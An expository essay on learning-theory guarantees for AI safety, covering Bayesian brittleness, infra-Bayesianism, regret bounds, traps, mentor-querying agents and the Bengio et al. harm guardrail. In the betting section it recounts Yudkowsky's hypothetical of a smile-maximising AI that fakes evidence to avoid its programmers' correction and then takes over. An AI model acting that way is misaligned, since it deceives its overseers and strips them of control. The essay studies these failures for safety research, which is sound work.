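Every computable environment still has positive weight, the bounds on prediction error all hold, and the agent accurately predicts the results of its own actions. It is wrong only about actions it never takes. Changing the universal computer adds only a constant to the error bound for prediction, but Leike and Hutter prove that it can turn AIXI into a near-copy of any computable policy, however bad. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) produces the same effect by pairing each environment with a more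 heavily weighted copy that punishes deviation from the policy.

More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from the posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Such an agent will eventually depart from π and learn whether the punishment is real. If it is, however, departing from π causes the catastrophe.

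### A good fit with the wrong tail

Someone who fits a normal distribution to a large sample will learn the true mean and standard deviation, whatever the shape of the true distribution. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, calculate how wrong the tail can be. The fitted distribution puts the chance of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean at about 2 in a billion. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can put it at 1 in 36, 14 million times higher. They concede that this comparison is extreme, because a moderate sample would show that such data are not normal. A more realistic danger is a distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails, which a sample of ordinary size may not reveal.

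Their main theorems show that a tiny change to a model can greatly change its estimate. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 after observing a single value very close to ½. Under one model, the posterior estimate is ½. A second model is identical except in a narrow gap around ½, where most of its hypotheses make an observation a billion times less likely. Only the hypotheses that put nearly all their probability close to 1 have no gap. The observation therefore rules out almost all the others, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. The narrower the gap, the closer the two models are in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This result requires continuous outcomes and sufficiently precise observations. With a finite number of possible outcomes, Bayesian inference is robust.

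One could object that nobody would put a gap exactly where the data later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the least favourable prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. They also tried to exclude such gaps by allowing only hypotheses that give the observed data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In their example, the largest prior estimate of the chance of exceeding a threshold is 0.5. With α = 1, the largest posterior estimate is also 0.5, but then the data cannot favour one hypothesis over another. The largest posterior estimate rises to 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10, however many observations there are.

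They accept that one could instead measure robustness by how often two priors would disagree over random data. Their result still suggests that the least favourable answer over a set of priors may be useless if the set is defined only by closeness to some starting model.

### Checking, tempering and widening

One Bayesian reply is to check the model against the data before relying on it. This catches gross errors, though Owhadi and colleagues point out that one usually cannot be sure a model is correct. It would not have caught the error in the example of A and B, because B predicts the ordinary data better than A does, and a run of 1,000 steps without a failure is unsurprising under either hypothesis.

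They can also temper the update by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. In their 100-point example it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. Across their experiments it clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and was hardly worse when the model was right. With A and B, tempering only delays the shift towards B. At η = 0.4, the odds in favour of B after 1,000 steps are 17 to 1 instead of 1,130 to 1, but they reach 1,130 to 1 after 2,500 steps.

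Widening the class works better here. We can add a hypothesis C that combines B's predictions of ordinary data with A's failure rate, and give all three hypotheses equal weight. After 1,000 steps without a failure, B is ahead of C by only 1.1 to 1, and the estimated failure rate is about 1 in 21,000. The original prior tied the failure rate to an irrelevant difference in how A and B predict ordinary data, and adding C removes that tie. A developer who cares about a rare failure should therefore use a prior that lets that failure's rate vary separately from everything else.

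Sometimes no choice of prior weights over a class of predictors works well. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) considers a coin that lands heads one time in three, and all the infinite sequences typical of it. Each such sequence has a predictor that behaves like the coin as long as the data match that sequence, and otherwise predicts a third symbol forever. On its own sequence, each predictor loses 0.92 bits per flip. A Bayesian mixture has to spread its weight over uncountably many of these predictors, so it loses another 0.92 bits per flip on average in finding the right one. Its total loss of about 1.84 bits per flip is worse than the 1.58 bits lost by guessing uniformly among the three symbols. The plain coin, which is not in the class, would lose only 0.92 bits per flip on all of these sequences.

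Ryabko's result applies only when the class of predictors is uncountable and does not contain the truth. If the class is countable, a mixture falls behind any member by at most a constant. If the class contains the truth and some predictor's average error vanishes on every member, then some Bayesian predictor's does too. The problem is not specific to Bayesian methods, since Ryabko expects other standard ways of combining predictors to fail on the same example.

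People cannot widen the class indefinitely, because an agent is part of the world it is trying to predict and so cannot hold a complete model of it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes this argument, but a commenter on the post objects that learning need not involve simulation. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but one query about a fully connected network reveals which function it is. The reply is that such cases are contrived, and that any class people could specify and an agent could learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

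### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without that exact description. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who developed it with Alex Appel, explains the idea in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A hypothesis is no longer one probability distribution but a convex set of them, meaning that the set also contains every mixture of its members. The set can express a partial regularity. For a sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with no restriction at all on the others. The agent has a prior over such sets and chooses the policy π that maximises

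Σ w(h) min E[utility of π],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h and the minimum over the distributions in h. The value is thus an average across hypotheses and a worst case within each.

In the earlier example, a hypothesis could make the same predictions as B about ordinary data but allow any failure rate from 0 to 1 in 1,000. The agent evaluates that hypothesis at a rate of 1 in 1,000, however well it predicts the ordinary data. But someone has to put that range into the hypothesis first.

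*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how planning for the worst case can protect an agent. A powerful predictor chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask the agent. Each question is equally likely to have either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question doesn't depend on its answers expects to profit. But the predictor asks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent has both answers right only a quarter of the time, so it loses about 48 cents per round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way the question could be chosen, finds that betting loses money in the worst case, and declines to bet.

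Updating is harder than in ordinary Bayesian inference. Updating every distribution in the set, which is the obvious method, can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. If the ball drawn is yellow, the agent gets $1 automatically. If not, the agent learns this and bets $1 on red or black. A plan to bet on black pays with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, while a plan to bet on red may pay with probability only 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black, which has the better worst case. But when it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution, the chance of black could be as low as 0 while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so it switches to red.

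The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by storing a scale factor and a constant with each distribution. The scale factor gives the probability of the observation, and the constant gives the expected payoff in the cases that did not happen. In the urn, if a fraction y of the balls are yellow, a bet on black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, and a bet on red is worth 1/3 + y, which may be only 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also stores such a constant.

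Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how well an agent can learn in this setting. A hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each action, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from the set each round, based on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis counts as true if the environment always stays within its sets, so several can be true at once. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. An agent with low regret gets at least about as much reward as the highest of these guarantees, without knowing how the adversary behaves.

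The learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a simulated bettor that profits when the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's sets. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. Total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. For N hypotheses, the total prediction error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, similar to the ln(1/w) bound for ordinary Bayesian prediction.

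For problems with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy also improve on *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), whose regret bound for a simpler problem grew with the square of the number of dimensions, while theirs grows in proportion to that number. Even so, if S, A and H are all 10 and one ignores constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth of the maximum reward only after 100 million episodes. The method is also not computationally efficient, and their upper and lower bounds do not match.

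The standard of comparison is also lenient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that matching the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the easier standard because, in some of these problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

### How much the infra-Bayesian guarantees cover

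The truth still has to lie inside one of the sets, and the set has to be narrow enough to be useful. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees that are currently provable "pretty weak". Its main example is an agent that behaves sensibly except that it takes an action that needlessly lowers its reward as long as its observations keep alternating between two values. If every hypothesis treats rounds as independent, a long alternating sequence is extremely improbable, so this flaw adds almost nothing to the expected regret, even though the agent would make the mistake every round in a world where the observations do alternate.

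Infra-Bayesian agents can have the same flaw. An adversary strong enough to produce the alternating sequence could do more harm by producing the worse observation every time, so the agent need not prepare for the sequence. A partial regularity can remove this kind of flaw. Suppose the bad observation comes in every round whose number is not divisible by a square such as 4 or 9, which is about 61% of rounds. A hypothesis that guarantees a good observation in every fourth and every ninth round leaves an adversary free to produce the bad one in 67% of rounds. The adversary would give up the bad observation in only 6% of rounds to trick the agent into a damaging action, so an agent with low regret must prepare for this. According to the post, this approach is promising, but it is doubtful that anyone can say which regularities would be enough for the real world.

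The post also describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. Then several good things happen that no hypothesis explains. These leave the agent better off than in the worst case it was preparing for, so its guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove. A commenter who defends the theory replies that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. The commenter also proposes a stronger requirement to exclude the behaviour, but then finds that it makes no sense as stated. The commenter suggests that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then to learn.

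That suggestion is tolerable for a burned hand, but not for an action with permanent consequences, which learning theorists call a trap. Suppose the first action leads to either permanent success or permanent failure, and two hypotheses disagree about which action leads to which. No policy has low regret under both. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do then. The regret bounds exclude traps by assuming that mistakes are recoverable, for instance because each episode starts afresh.

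## Theorems that hold in every environment

Guarantees from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning and online learning don't use a prior, so a wrong prior can't undermine them. PAC learning bounds a system's error rate for every possible data distribution, provided that the system is used on inputs from the same distribution as its training examples. Online learning bounds regret for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks. Both guarantees are worst-case over environments, but each still averages over something other than environments.

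### Error rates under any distribution

Suppose a developer has N candidate filters for harmful requests and m labelled examples, all independent draws from one unknown distribution. The developer picks a filter that makes no mistakes on the examples. A filter with a true error rate above ε gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). At most N filters are that bad, so the chance that any of them has a perfect record is below N e^(−εm). To bring this chance down to δ, the developer needs

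m = ln(N/δ) / ε

examples. With 1,000 filters, 1,152 examples are enough for 99% confidence that the chosen filter's error rate is at most 1%. If no filter has a perfect record, a similar argument limits the gap between each filter's error rate on the examples and its true error rate, though more loosely.

The theorem allows any distribution, but its error rate is an average over inputs drawn from that distribution. The filter may get one kind of request wrong every time, as long as that kind makes up no more than 1% of the distribution. If such requests become common after release, the theorem no longer applies. Reducing ε to one in a million raises the number of examples needed to 11.5 million and still does not protect against a change in the distribution.

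### Competing with the best expert

Online learning drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. In each of T rounds, N experts give advice, the learner follows one of them, and then the learner sees how everyone's advice turned out. An expert can be a person, a model or a fixed rule. The standard method is the Hedge algorithm, also known as weighted majority:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1/N.
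2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow its advice.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is between 0 and 1 and η sets the speed of learning. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.

To bound the regret, leave out the rescaling and follow the total weight. It can't fall below the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηB)/N if that expert's total loss is B. In each round, a standard inequality shows that the total is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the learner's expected loss in that round. Combining the two facts, the learner's expected total loss exceeds B by at most

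(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2), as *MetaCURL* (2024) also states. For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 experts, η is about 0.074 and each term is 93. On average over its own random choices, the learner makes at most about 186 more mistakes than the best expert. The chance that it exceeds its expected number of mistakes by over 152 is at most 1%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first proves a simpler bound of √(2T ln N), which would allow 372 extra mistakes.

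Hedge's guarantee depends on its random choice. Suppose that one expert always answers 0 and another always answers 1. An opponent who can predict the learner's answers can make the learner wrong in every one of 10,000 rounds, although the better expert is wrong in at most 5,000. Under Hedge, the opponent may know the algorithm and the weights, but not the next random draw.

The update closely resembles Bayes' rule, and is identical to it when the loss is log loss and η is 1. With log loss, a smaller η gives the tempered update that SafeBayes uses. The starting weights can be unequal to favour a particular expert, and ln(1/w) then replaces ln N in the bound for an expert with starting weight w. The difference from Bayes' rule is that the regret bound doesn't require any expert to be right.

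This guarantee is worst-case over environments but averaged over rounds. An excess of 186 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is less than 2%, yet any one of them could be catastrophic. The bound also assumes that no loss exceeds 1. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses up to L, and with the best η the bound grows in proportion to L. If the loss from a catastrophe is a million times the loss from an ordinary mistake, the bound allows an excess loss of 186 million, equal to 186 catastrophes.

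### The betting example and the change of context

Jacob Steinhardt relies on regret bounds in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. Suppose he knows nothing about horses but can watch other people bet before placing his own bet. After a fairly small number of races, he can be sure of doing almost as well as the best of them, even if there are a billion of them and their results are correlated in complicated ways. For a billion bettors and 10,000 races, the bound above is 322. If results in any one race differ by at most $1, he falls behind the best bettor by at most about 3 cents per race, though he may still lose money if all the bettors do.

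Steinhardt argues that this kind of guarantee is more explicit than a Bayesian one. The frequentist assumes that at least one model in a class has a low error and guarantees an error only slightly higher than that model's. The Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior and guarantees results at least as good as any other method's. Steinhardt points out that the Bayesian assumption is rarely true, so when Bayesian methods work well, some other, unstated assumption must be responsible. He also extends the regret bound to every computer program, with longer programs requiring more data, which gives a frequentist counterpart of Solomonoff's theory.

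In the comments, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how such an algorithm would handle a self-improving AI that maximises smiles. So far it has always produced smiles by making people happy. Once it is clever enough to realise that its programmers would correct this goal, it fakes the evidence. When it has the technology, it covers the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky calls this the Context Change Problem and had used it earlier to argue against guarantees based on an AI's past behaviour. He sketches an alternative, a Bayesian AI that learns what people value and asks its programmers when its model is ambiguous.

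The regret bound permits this failure. Suppose two experts agree for 9,999 rounds and disagree in the last, when one of them recommends a catastrophe. Their records are identical until then, so their weights are too. If they are the only experts, the learner has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, yet its expected regret is only ½ if the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights is in the same position. An unequal prior would break the tie, but no evidence from the first 9,999 rounds could show whether it favored the right expert.

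Steinhardt doubts the example is a useful test, because any proposed solution leaves so much unspecified. He also thinks an agent with anything close to human-level ability would be robust to changes of context. Another commenter replies that humans very often make mistakes when context changes. Steinhardt's point about robustness also doesn't fully address the example, in which the AI understands its new situation perfectly well but has the wrong goal.

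His more concrete reply is to add an action called "query programmer" with a small fixed loss, such as 0.001. Asking is then worthwhile whenever acting alone has a higher expected loss, and the AI becomes more independent as its uncertainty falls. He admits that this needs some upper limit on the regret from the other actions. Without any assumptions, he says, "moving any speck of dust might cause the universe to explode". For every program that fits the past, a slightly longer one fits it equally well and assigns an enormous loss to the next decision. A Bayesian gives that program a low weight, but Steinhardt thinks this makes the problem look solved and distracts from the question of which assumptions are acceptable.

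### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Hedge's regret bound compares the learner with experts who face the same rounds, regardless of the learner's earlier actions. An agent whose actions change its situation needs a stronger guarantee. If none of its actions are irreversible, prior-averaged and worst-case guarantees largely coincide in the long run. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that if a prior gives positive weight to every environment in a countable class, the prior-averaged regret tends to zero exactly when the regret in each environment does. One direction of the proof applies the division rule to regret.

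With a trap, such as the earlier choice between permanent success and permanent failure, worst-case regret can be much higher than prior-averaged regret. An agent that picks one of the two actions with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in one environment and p in the other, as a share of the maximum, so its worst-case regret is at least 50%. If the prior gives one environment a probability of 99%, however, the agent can reduce its average regret to 1%. Learning cannot improve either figure, because the agent has to act before it has any evidence.

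Averaging over outcomes can also hide traps, which are sets of states that an agent cannot leave and that do not contain its goal. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only the mean of the possible futures cannot avoid them.

Requiring an agent to succeed in every environment can even lead it into a trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent certain to become optimal in any computable environment must keep trying every computable course of action, of any finite length, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Optimal here means that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically.

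The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the agent eventually stops trying a course of action. Some computable environment matches the true one up to that point, but there one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. It therefore never becomes optimal in the second, which contradicts the guarantee. The argument requires that the true environment does not already offer near-maximal reward forever.

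If the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually do so with probability 1. Otherwise the opportunities stop, and Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. Thompson sampling, which the previous section described as a remedy for dogmatic priors, is one of the methods that lead to one of these two outcomes.

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays ½. A second action either pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or always pays 0. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step. After it has tried the second action at step 100 and received nothing, the chance that this action will ever pay is only 1 in 103. One more try is worth at most 0.46, compared with ½ for the safe action, so the agent keeps to the safe action and may miss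 a better reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he could not safely test.

### Asking for help

An agent can learn which actions are dangerous without trying them if it can ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove when this is enough. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has occurred so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

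Multiplying the chances of survival in each round makes the standard much stricter. If each of Hedge's 186 extra mistakes carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 15%. For the regret to vanish, the total risk beyond the mentor's must tend to zero, not just the average risk per round. The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor must also tend to zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

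Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: if the mentor's action was right for one input, using it for another costs at most L times the distance between them. Even so, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Take a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, two actions and L = 1:

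1. Divide the interval into 10,000 sections and toss a coin in each to decide which action is safe.
2. Make the wrong action harmless at the edges of a section and let its risk rise to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The average risk is 1 in 40,000, and local generalization holds.
3. Let the agent ask 1,000 questions. They cover at most 1,000 sections, and the answers reveal nothing about the other 9,000.
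4. In those sections the agent can only guess, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times.

Its chance of surviving all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always survives. No single mistake is very dangerous, but the risk adds up over many mistakes.

The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn, meaning one with a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard the class is to learn against an opponent. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker requirement, is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated. The agent runs a version of Hedge over the policies in the class, but before taking an action, it asks for help if the current input is far from every input for which the mentor chose that action. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help limits the harm from each one. As the number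 of rounds grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with questions tend to zero. The result holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization and requires no prior over them.

The rates are slow when it takes many numbers to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks the mentor in 10% of rounds. With ten dimensions, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks in 72% of rounds. A low regret also means little unless the mentor is almost always safe.

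In that model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward and whose actions can permanently change which situations they reach. It compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned on the mentor's own path, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. The main step shows that an agent whose total regret in the catastrophe problem is r earns at most about rT less than the mentor over T steps. Since r tends to zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step.

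The result is striking because it covers infinitely many states and the agent is never reset. But with ten-dimensional states, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth of the maximum reward only after 10²² steps. The agent also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. In Yudkowsky's example, the moment when the AI becomes able to deceive its programmers would have to register as unfamiliar. Other designs, such as the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), combine a mentor with a Bayesian prior.

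### What worst-case demands cost

No learner can do well against every possibility. If a coin toss decides the right answer in each round, every method is wrong about half the time. Hedge's guarantee still holds, but only because the experts are guessing too. By luck, the best of 1,000 guessing experts will make about 160 fewer mistakes than the learner over 10,000 rounds, so no algorithm could have a bound much lower than 186. PAC learning has the same limit. If the developer considers every possible filter on k different requests, N is 2^k, and for any useful error rate the formula requires more examples than there are requests. These results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and they imply that a useful guarantee needs a restricted class.

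Checking a worst-case claim can also be intractable. Yao (2025) shows in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying that a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. A single unsafe input proves a system unsafe, but no known method can always quickly rule one out. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A fast, fully general safety checker would therefore solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

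The theorem doesn't support Yao's conclusion that the error rates society will demand, such as one in a billion, are impossible to verify for capable systems. It covers a non-zero tolerance only if that tolerance is below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. For a system that takes 30 yes-or-no inputs, with all combinations equally likely, that rate is already below one in a billion, and it halves with each further input. About 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would give 99% confidence in an error rate below one in a billion, however many inputs there are. That is a lot of testing, but it is not intractable. The theorem also concerns the hardest systems to verify, and developers may be able to build ones that are easier to verify. Yao lists limiting capability for this purpose as one way forward.

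However, random tests give only an average over inputs. Yao argues that this is not enough for capable AI, for the reason Shlegeris gave: a powerful optimiser with the wrong goal will search for the rare cases that the tests missed. *The Alignment Trap* also claims that safe policies make up such a vanishingly small share of all policies that random sampling would never find one. But in its own simulation of 50,000 simple policies, 0.372% met the safety threshold.

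A third drawback is excess caution. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent without a mentor that can act, or abstain and receive a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad, and similar inputs have similar rewards. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and its average regret tends to zero if the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

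Caution also fails if every input is far from familiar ones. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and acting either earns 1 in every round or loses 999 in every round. An agent that tries acting even once may lose 999, and one that always abstains may give up 1,000, so no algorithm can guarantee small regret in both cases. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should then always abstain, which is sensible if the loss is a death and the gain is a slightly faster delivery.

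### The prior behind a worst-case rule

Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that, under suitable conditions, a minimax rule is also Bayes-optimal for some prior. This is the least favourable prior, the one under which the lowest achievable average loss is highest. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, explain that such a prior exists if there are finitely many hypotheses and the decision-maker may randomise.

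Suppose a developer has to release a system or withhold it. Withholding a safe system causes a loss of 1 in missed benefits, and releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of 99. The other two outcomes cause no loss. If the developer releases the system with probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p if the system is safe and 99p if it is unsafe. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1%, where both are 0.99.

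The least favourable prior gives a 1% chance that the system is unsafe. Under this prior, releasing and withholding both have an expected loss of 0.99, so the minimax rule is Bayes-optimal. The most pessimistic prior, certainty that the system is unsafe, is not the least favourable, because a developer who held it would withhold the system and lose nothing. If the evidence supports a probability of 1 in 10,000, the minimax rule still has an expected loss of 0.99, a hundred times that of releasing the system. But if that figure is wrong and the system is unsafe, releasing it incurs a loss of 99.

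With infinitely many hypotheses, the worst-case loss can exceed the Bayes loss under every prior. Duanmu and colleagues give an example in which nature and a statistician each pick a number from the list 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and the smaller number wins. For any strategy the statistician adopts, nature can pick a number that is almost certain to be smaller, so the worst-case loss is 1. The statistician can do the same against any prior over nature's choices, so the Bayes loss is −1 under every prior. The usual theorems exclude such cases by requiring, for example, that the set of hypotheses is compact and that the loss varies continuously.

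A related result, the complete class theorem, features in the dispute between Steinhardt and Yudkowsky. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states it for rules that can't be improved in one environment without doing worse in another. Under similar conditions, every such rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. Yudkowsky lists the theorem among his reasons for treating Bayesian reasoning as the standard, though he says it is the one he understands least. Steinhardt objects that the theorem allows many terrible rules and doesn't indicate which prior to use, whereas minimax at least provides a way to choose.

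That choice still depends on which hypotheses are in the class. Suppose someone adds a third possibility to the release decision, in which the system is safe and withholding it causes a loss of 99 because it would have prevented a disaster. The minimax rule now releases the system with probability 50% instead of 1%, and the worst-case loss rises from 0.99 to 49.5. The new hypothesis has this effect however implausible it is, because a minimax rule cannot give a hypothesis less weight for being unlikely. The only alternative is to leave it out, which is equivalent to giving it no weight at all.

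## Bayesian bounds that follow the most cautious plausible hypothesis

A minimax rule gives an implausible hypothesis as much influence as any other, while averaging over hypotheses gives it almost none. Some Bayesian designs fall between the two by using the posterior to select the plausible hypotheses and then acting on the most pessimistic of them.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an AI's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. The paper explains the idea with a committee of experts. Every member's theory fits the data equally well, and one member is right, but we don't know which. Suppose that 19 of 20 members think an action is harmless, while the other gives it a 90% chance of causing harm. The average is 4.5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% allows the action. If the dissenter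 is right, the true probability is 90%, which is also the most the division rule allows (4.5% divided by the dissenter's weight of 1/20). A guardrail that uses the committee's highest estimate can't underestimate the probability of harm, whichever member is right.

Theories are not equally credible, and a guardrail that took every conceivable one into account would block everything. It needs a cutoff that excludes far-fetched theories but keeps the true one. Nobody knows which theory is true, and misleading data could push the true theory's weight very low. The harm bound depends on a limit to how far that weight can fall.

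### The harm bound

Each theory gives a probability for every sequence of observations, so the observations can depend on one another and on what the agent has done. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for every proposed action. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. The proof has four steps:

1. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's weight by μ(z)/ξ(z). Here μ(z) is the true probability of z, and ξ(z) is the mixture's. The inverse of the truth's weight is therefore multiplied by ξ(z)/μ(z).
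2. The expected value of that factor is the sum of μ(z) × ξ(z)/μ(z) over the observations that can occur. This is a sum of the probabilities ξ(z), so it is at most 1. The inverse weight therefore never rises in expectation.
3. Think of the inverse weight as a share price. If it had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, wait for that price and expect a profit. This is impossible if the price never rises in expectation.
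4. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the truth's weight never falls below δw.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and a rival theory with equal weight gives heads a probability of 90%. The inverse of the true theory's weight starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2, so its expected value after one flip is still 2.

Bengio and colleagues then rank the theories by posterior weight. They count a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. That combined weight is at most 1, so every theory with a weight of α or more qualifies. If α is less than δw, the true theory stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the set assigns. This guarantee covers all actions and times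 at once, so δ limits the chance that the bound ever fails during the system's life.

If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. A theory with a posterior weight of 1 in 20,000 must then be able to block an action. The plausible set is always finite, but if the leading theory has a weight of 10%, the set could contain about 46,000 theories.

| Prior weight of the truth | Cutoff for δ = 5% | Cutoff for δ = 1 in a million |
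|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in a trillion |

The last column matters for catastrophic failures, because a 5% chance of losing the guarantee is a lot if losing it could be fatal.

The limit on how far the truth's weight can fall is close to the best possible. Suppose a particular first observation has probability δ under the truth and probability 1 under its only rival. With probability δ, that observation occurs and cuts the truth's weight from w to about δw. If the two theories agree about everything afterwards, no later data can restore the weight.

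Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound by applying the division rule to the posterior. This bound is the largest product of a theory's weight and its harm estimate, divided by δw. With the same numbers, a theory with a weight of 1% and a harm estimate of 1% makes the bound 200%, which is uninformative. Using the plausible set avoids this division.

These bounds can make an agent too cautious. A prior like Solomonoff's gives weight to variants of the truth that agree with all the data so far but predict disaster if the agent takes some particular new action. A variant that takes 10 more bits to describe than the truth keeps about a thousandth of the truth's weight as long as the two agree. When the truth's weight is close to 1, the variant's weight is about 20 times the cutoff of 0.00005, so the variant blocks the action. Steinhardt's worry about the speck of dust therefore applies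 to every disaster with a short enough description. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem, and their simulation with exploding slot machines shows its downside.

### Independent data

A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm estimate and uses the estimate of the theory with the largest product. If the theories are distinct and countable, and the true theory has positive prior weight, the true theory eventually gains the highest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on, no other theory has a higher weight, so a theory can match the true theory's product only if its harm estimate is at least as high. After that point, the rule cannot underestimate the true probability of harm.

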